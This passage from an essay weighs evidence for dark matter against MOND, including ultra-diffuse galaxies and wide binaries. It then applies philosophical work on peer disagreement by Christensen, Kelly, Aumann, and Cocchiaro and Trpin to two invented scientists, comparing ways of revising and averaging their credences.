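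Other galaxies make this defence less convincing. Nagesh, Freundlich and colleagues (2024), in *Simulations of cluster ultra-diffuse galaxies in MOND*, discuss similar galaxies in the Coma cluster, whose dispersions match MOND's predictions for isolated galaxies. When the cluster's external field is included, however, MOND predicts speeds lower than those observed. One proposed explanation is that tides have heated the galaxies, speeding up their stars. MOND's supporters would therefore be using tides to explain speeds that are too high in Coma and too low near NGC 1052. Both explanations could be true, since a disturbed galaxy may first heat up and later expand. But unless someone calculates the effect for particular orbits, MOND's supporters could use tides to explain away almost any result.

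The evidence for the external field effect is also mixed. In 2020, Chae, McGaugh and colleagues reported a strong detection in the rotation curves of disk galaxies. But Dispatches from Turtle Island (2026) quotes a later study by Yong Tian, McGaugh and colleagues in which the effect seems, on average, to play only a secondary role in dwarf galaxies in groups and clusters. Anyone who relies on the effect to explain DF9 should say why it is stronger there.

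#### A neighbour with dark matter

Vaz and colleagues measured another galaxy on the line, LEDA 4014647. Its stellar mass is about 9.5 × 10⁷ solar masses, not far below DF9's, but its velocity dispersion is 15.8 ± 2.0 kilometres per second. Under Newton's law, about 70 percent of the mass in its inner half must be dark.

MOND's formula for an isolated galaxy predicts a dispersion of about 17 kilometres per second, which matches this galaxy well without any dark matter. But MOND must also explain why DF9, with slightly more visible mass, has a much lower dispersion. The difference between the two measurements is only about 2σ, so more precise observations might shrink it.

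Supporters of dark matter have an explanation, but not yet a strong test. LEDA 4014647 could be what remains of one of the two galaxies that collided, since most of its stars seem to be older than the collision. It could also be an unrelated galaxy that happens to lie in the same direction. Vaz and colleagues conclude that their result neither supports nor disproves the collision.

Galaxies elsewhere may be more useful. Vaz and colleagues describe FCC 224, in the Fornax cluster, as another galaxy short of dark matter, with a more secure distance and a companion that may be similar. But some earlier claims of this kind have not held up well. *Gas-rich "ultra-diffuse" galaxies are consistent with the baryonic Tully-Fisher relation* (2024) finds that astronomers had underestimated the uncertainty in some galaxies' tilt or distance. With larger error bars, those galaxies are consistent with MOND.

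### Results that should change each side's mind

Both sides can name observations that would count against their own theory. The results below should change the confidence of anyone who has not completely ruled out the other theory.

| Who should become less confident | Result | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of dark matter | Wide binaries show a confirmed gravity boost of about 1.4 | Dark matter might exist as well |
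| Supporters of dark matter | Simulations with well-tested feedback still cannot reproduce the radial acceleration relation | Dark matter might interact with ordinary matter in an unknown way |
| Supporters of dark matter | A relativistic version of MOND correctly predicts a new cosmological measurement, with no parameter left to adjust | Whether its extra fields are a kind of dark matter |
| Supporters of MOND | Wide binaries show no boost | Versions of MOND that predict a smaller effect |
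| Supporters of MOND | Several isolated, undisturbed galaxies have the low dispersions that Newton's law gives for their stars alone | Errors in the galaxies' distances or stellar masses |
| Supporters of MOND | Laboratories detect a particle abundant enough to be the cosmic dark matter | Why galaxies follow MOND's formula so closely |

McGaugh's conditions for accepting dark matter seem to have become stricter. In the emails, McGaugh expected to feel "a great sigh of relief" if laboratories detected WIMPs, because "then we'll know the answer". In November 2026, on Triton Station, McGaugh also required dark matter to explain naturally why galaxies behave as MOND predicts, and called the search for particles hopeless. A confirmed particle with the right abundance would be powerful evidence for dark matter even before anyone had that explanation, though it is reasonable to want one.

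Supporters of dark matter can make the same mistake by always expecting the next simulation to explain the relation or the next detector to find the particle. McGaugh asked Carroll how anyone would know when to stop looking for new candidates. Physicists can't tell from any single failed search, so they need to state what they expect before each one.

A and B could do the same for the next ultradiffuse galaxy. Before anyone measures its dispersion, they would need to agree on its distance, which signs of disturbance would disqualify it, and the speeds each theory predicts. If they still gave different likelihoods, they would at least know which assumption to test next.

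## Decide what each scientist should do on learning of the disagreement

Suppose the invented scientists A and B reached their credences in dark matter, 0.87 and 0.04, by reasonable steps, and then met. Each now knows that someone just as competent, with the same observations, strongly disagrees. Learning this can make an opinion unreasonable even if it was reasonable before. Smith defends a version of this idea in *Unacknowledged Permissivism*.

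An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and competent as oneself on a question. According to conciliationism, anyone who learns that a peer disagrees should move their credence substantially towards the peer's. On steadfast views, people may keep their credence, at least in some cases.

### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people who add a 20 percent tip to a restaurant bill and split it equally. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

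Probability theory supports this. Suppose each friend is right 95 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The chance that only the first friend is right is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the chance for the second is the same. The chance that both are wrong is 0.0025. The chance that they disagree is the sum of these three, 0.0975, so once they know they disagree, each answer has a probability of 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49. If the second friend were right only 90 percent of the time, the probabilities would be about 0.66 for the first friend's answer and 0.31 for the second's.

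Christensen's rule is to judge who probably made the mistake without relying on the disputed reasoning. Otherwise either friend could dismiss any disagreement by saying, "It's $43, so you must be wrong." The rule still allows people to reject absurd answers. If one friend says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can stay confident. Checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the first friend has evidently not done it.

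### The steadfast reply

In 2005 the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion. If the correct share is $43, the arithmetic supports the friend who said so, and only the other has made a mistake.

Christensen replies that this would also allow an ordinary diner to ignore 17 expert calculators who all got $45. Even if the diner were right, it would be irrational to stay just as confident. Similarly, a doctor might work out a dose and then learn that a drug they took earlier makes 99 percent of people miscalculate doses. The doctor should have the dose checked, even if it is correct.

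Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, points out another absurd result. Someone who blamed the peer for most of their disagreements could conclude that the peer was less reliable just by counting those cases.

Kelly later defended the Total Evidence View in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). On this view, a person should believe whatever their total evidence supports, counting both the original evidence and the peer's opinion. This seems right in principle, but it gives A and B little practical help, because each thinks the original evidence favours their own side.

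### When both sides reasoned well

At least one of the friends in the restaurant has made a mistake, but A and B may both have reasoned correctly from different assumptions. Christensen gives an example closer to their case, in which two doctors examine the same patient and consider two diagnoses. One diagnosis is simpler, and the other fits the symptoms slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and has a credence of 0.65 in the simpler diagnosis. The second cares more about fit and has a credence of 0.35 in the simpler diagnosis, which calls for an extremely painful treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to prescribe this treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's opinion just as well. In his view, the doctor should either judge that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards the colleague's credence.

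In the later paper that introduced the Epistemic Hippie, Christensen distinguishes people who are equally likely to be rational from people who are equally likely to be accurate. In his example, Bruno and Callie are detectives with equally good records of identifying the culprit. They study the same file and become confident that different people are guilty. An all-knowing oracle then tells them that both have reasoned perfectly. Bruno no longer has reason to suspect a mistake in his reasoning, but he still has reason to become less confident, because Callie's record makes her opinion good evidence about who did it.

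So conciliationism can apply even when nobody has reasoned badly, but it requires evidence that the other person is about as likely to be right. Bruno and Callie have a record of many solved cases, whereas A and B have no such record. A therefore has no good evidence that B is equally accurate on this question, or that B is less accurate. This weakens the case for moving halfway towards B's view, but it doesn't give A a reason to ignore B.

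Levinstein (2015), in *Permissive Rationality and Sensitivity*, considers someone who plans to keep her credence whatever her peer's turns out to be. She must think that, given her own credence, his contains no further information about the truth. This assumption is hard to justify, because even a less informed peer can add information. A poll of 500 voters is less informative than a poll of 5,000, but anyone trying to predict an election would rather see both.

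Levinstein also imagines that these two people disagree about 500 independent claims. Her credence in each is 0.6, and his is 0.4. She is then more than 99.999 percent sure that at least 251 of the claims are true, and he is more than 99.999 percent sure that fewer than 251 are. Each would bet their life savings on their own view while admitting that the opposite bet was just as rational. Levinstein concludes that their credences should move closer together, but the argument does not show that they should become equal.

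A can reply that if A already knows B's starting odds and B's opinion about feedback, A can calculate B's credence of 0.04, so hearing it adds nothing. But it may still be informative that a competent astronomer chose those starting points, and A should find out why B chose them.

### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same priors must have the same credence in a claim if their credences are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

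A card game adapted from one of Aumann's examples shows how this works. A hidden card is equally likely to be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 4. Ann and Ben want to know whether the number is either 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether it is in the lower pair (1 and 2) or the upper pair (3 and 4), and Ben learns only whether it is 4.

Suppose the number is 1. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Ben knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, yet they disagree. This does not violate the theorem, because the credences are not common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the number could be 3, and then Ann would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

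Now suppose they take turns announcing their credences. Ben says 1/3, so Ann can rule out 4. If the number were 3, she would now know it, and her credence would drop to 0. She says 1/2 instead, so Ben can rule out 3, and his credence rises to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has told the other what they saw.

A and B can come close to common knowledge of their credences by talking honestly, but they started with different prior odds for dark matter. A common prior would also have to cover auxiliary hypotheses, such as the one about feedback. Ben could learn from Ann's announcement because it depended on something she had seen. If A and B had the same evidence before they considered the radial acceleration relation, they would have learned nothing new about galaxies by telling each other their starting credences.

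Aumann recognised this limit. He wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense when it is an indirect exchange of information, but not when the differences come from "innate" differences in priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, which is close to Uniqueness. If Harsanyi was right, A and B should have started with a common prior. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, so it cannot show that rational people must have one.

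The proof also needs assumptions that Aumann's short statement leaves out. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) examines four of them, including common knowledge that both people update by Bayes' rule.

### Splitting the difference

A and B could still decide to compromise. The simplest way is to average their credences, which gives 0.46. They could also average their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds. A's odds for dark matter are 6.67 to 1 and B's are 0.0444 to 1, so the result is

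√(6.67 × 0.0444) = 0.54

Odds of 0.54 to 1 equal a credence of 0.35 in dark matter. Under the first rule, A and B end up almost undecided, while under the second they consider modified gravity nearly twice as likely as dark matter. The table shows the results of the rules when B's initial credence is more extreme, or when a new observation is three times as probable under dark matter as under modified gravity.

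| Situation | Average of credences | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A has 0.87 and B has 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| A has 0.87 and B has 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| A and B compromise, then learn of the observation | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| A and B learn of the observation, then compromise | 0.54 | 0.62 |

If A and B take an ordinary average of their credences, the result depends on whether they meet before or after the observation, even though the timing of their meeting is not evidence about galaxies. Averaging the log-odds avoids this problem but gives extreme opinions a lot of influence. If B's credence were exactly zero, the compromise would be zero too, however confident A was.

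Neither rule accounts for how much evidence supports each credence. Aumann gives the example of two people who think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. After seeing one toss land heads, each should have a credence of 2/3 that the next will too. If they saw different tosses, sharing what they saw should raise their credences to 3/4, but any average of 2/3 and 2/3 is 2/3. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail also has a credence of 2/3, while someone who has seen a single toss land tails has a credence of 1/3. Their five tosses together support a credence of 4/7, or about 0.57, but both averaging rules give 1/2.

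Under Elga's own rule, which Sherman quotes, your credence that you are right after a disagreement should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right if such a disagreement arose. This differs from averaging the two credences. For A and B, the result depends on how reliable they think astronomers are about dark matter. Suppose both think that, after allowing for the evidence they have already counted, a competent astronomer is 60 percent likely to reject dark matter if it does not exist and 30 percent likely to reject it if it does. B's rejection then halves A's odds that dark matter exists, which lowers A's credence from 0.87 to 0.77. A's acceptance multiplies B's odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, which raises B's credence from 0.04 to 0.07. They are still far apart after both have taken the disagreement into account.

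### Exchanging reasons

A compromise can commit people to opinions that nobody has a reason to hold. Someone would reach the log-odds compromise of 0.35 by averaging A's and B's initial log-odds and averaging their log-likelihoods. That person would begin with odds of 6.3 to 1 for dark matter and give the radial acceleration relation a likelihood of about 0.08 under dark matter. In A and B's model of feedback, this likelihood means a 14 percent chance of a close tie between dark and visible matter, a figure that no simulation suggested.

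A and B would learn more by explaining to each other why A had thought a close tie 60 percent likely and B 2 percent. B could check whether modellers had adjusted A's favourite simulations to match the relation, and A could check whether B had overlooked any good simulations. If these checks persuaded either of them to accept the other's likelihood, much of the gap between their credences would close. They could also discover that both had relied on the same poor simulation, in which case neither original number would be worth averaging.

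The dispute over the median speed ratio of wide binaries is much like the one about the restaurant bill. Splitting the difference between 0.64 and 0.55 would give 0.595, which is probably wrong whichever group made the mistake. Both groups should be less confident in their own figure until they have rerun the calculation.

### Are scientists ever peers?

Philosophers who study disagreement often recommend conciliation, while philosophers of science often praise researchers who stick to their views. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) argue in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* that scientists face both demands. Their main example is a dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London. The two had roughly the same data but disagreed about how deadly the disease was and how many deaths strict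 measures would prevent in the long run.

Cocchiaro and Trpin count scientists as peers if they are in equally good positions to judge the question, which in science means having similar rates of success in the field. Requiring identical evidence, background and ability would leave no scientist with a peer. Peers can therefore work very differently. For example, researchers at two leading primate institutes, in Germany and Japan, design and interpret experiments in different ways but could be equally good judges of how great apes communicate by gesture. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest using qualifications, publications and grants to identify likely peers. They add that European Union grant panels often average their members' scores, as if all the members were equally good judges.

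Publications and grants can show that A and B are both able astronomers. They are weaker evidence that A and B are equally likely to be right about dark matter, because a scientist can publish excellent work on a question without knowing the answer.

Cocchiaro and Trpin also reject three other ways to avoid conciliation.

- **Both opinions are rational.** Like Christensen, they reply that a peer's disagreement can still be evidence that one's own opinion is inaccurate.
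- **The other person is no longer a peer.** A could say that anyone who rejects dark matter must be a poor judge of the evidence. But a mathematics undergraduate could use the same excuse to dismiss two professors with Fields Medals.
- **Most experts agree with me.** Ferguson said this in April 2020, when many of the relevant papers had not been through peer review and nobody could count expert opinion reliably. Experts who share a background also provide less independent support than their number suggests. Even a real majority would excuse only one side, so A could not use it to show that B may hold out too.

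### Why science benefits from people who hold out

Cocchiaro and Trpin cite the philosopher Philip Kitcher for the idea that a scientific community does better when its members pursue different theories and methods. A simple calculation shows the advantage of this division of labour. Suppose ten research teams all think dark matter is 80 percent likely and modified gravity 20 percent likely. A team working on the true hypothesis has a 30 percent chance of proving it, independently of the others. If all ten work on dark matter, the chance that somebody proves the truth is

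0.8 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 0.78

If three of them switch to modified gravity, it is

0.8 × (1 − 0.7⁷) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7³) = 0.87

Holding out can also keep a community from settling on a mistaken view too soon. Cocchiaro and Trpin report that Kevin Zollman showed this with computer models in which some scientists resisted strong evidence. Suppose a new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one cures 50 percent. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has about a one in six chance of curing four or fewer. If that happens and every doctor abandons it, nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. A stubborn doctor who keeps testing it may eventually show that it is better.

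MOND's supporters have done something similar for astronomy. Without them, fewer people would have tested Newton's law with wide binaries, and any failure of the law at low accelerations could have gone unnoticed.

### Does a benefit to science make a belief rational?

Cocchiaro and Trpin propose a pluralist answer, in which scientists should weigh the reasons to conciliate against the reasons to keep their own view in each case. Keeping their view is better when new evidence is likely and the community needs a variety of approaches. Conciliating is better in simple factual disputes that further research is unlikely to change. Cocchiaro and Trpin also consider how urgently people need a decision and the personal and ethical values that influence scientists, though they don't claim that these values always make it rational to keep a belief.

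This is useful advice about research, but it doesn't distinguish between believing a theory and working on it. The prospect of better data from the Gaia satellite is a good reason for B to keep working on MOND, but not to stay as confident in it today, because nobody yet knows which side the data will favour.

All ten teams had the same credences, but three still worked on the less likely hypothesis. The ten teams' chance of success would not have changed if those three had believed in modified gravity, unless the belief made them work better. Likewise, the stubborn doctor helps by continuing to test the treatment, and can do that while thinking it is probably worse.

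Belief might make people work better, since few scientists want to spend decades on an idea they expect to fail. Suppose that, if modified gravity is true, confidence would raise each of the three teams' chances of proving it from 30 to 40 percent. The community's chance of proving the truth would then rise by about 2.5 percentage points. That could be a good reason to hire some enthusiasts, but it would not make modified gravity any more likely to be true, just as an offer of research money for believing in MOND would not.

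Cocchiaro and Trpin partly accept this. They say scientists who don't change their minds may be at fault as individuals but excusable because the community benefits. They go too far when they suggest that Giesecke and Ferguson may therefore have been epistemically rational not to change their minds. The two could have kept investigating different strategies while each became less confident that his own was right.

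Confidence that goes beyond the evidence also does harm when other people rely on it. Cocchiaro and Trpin cite research suggesting that stricter measures would have substantially reduced the harm the pandemic did to people in Sweden. Less is at stake in a dispute about galaxies, but funders and other astronomers still use experts' stated opinions to decide what to believe and which projects to support. B can ask for telescope time by explaining what a test of MOND would reveal, without claiming to be more confident in MOND than the evidence justifies.
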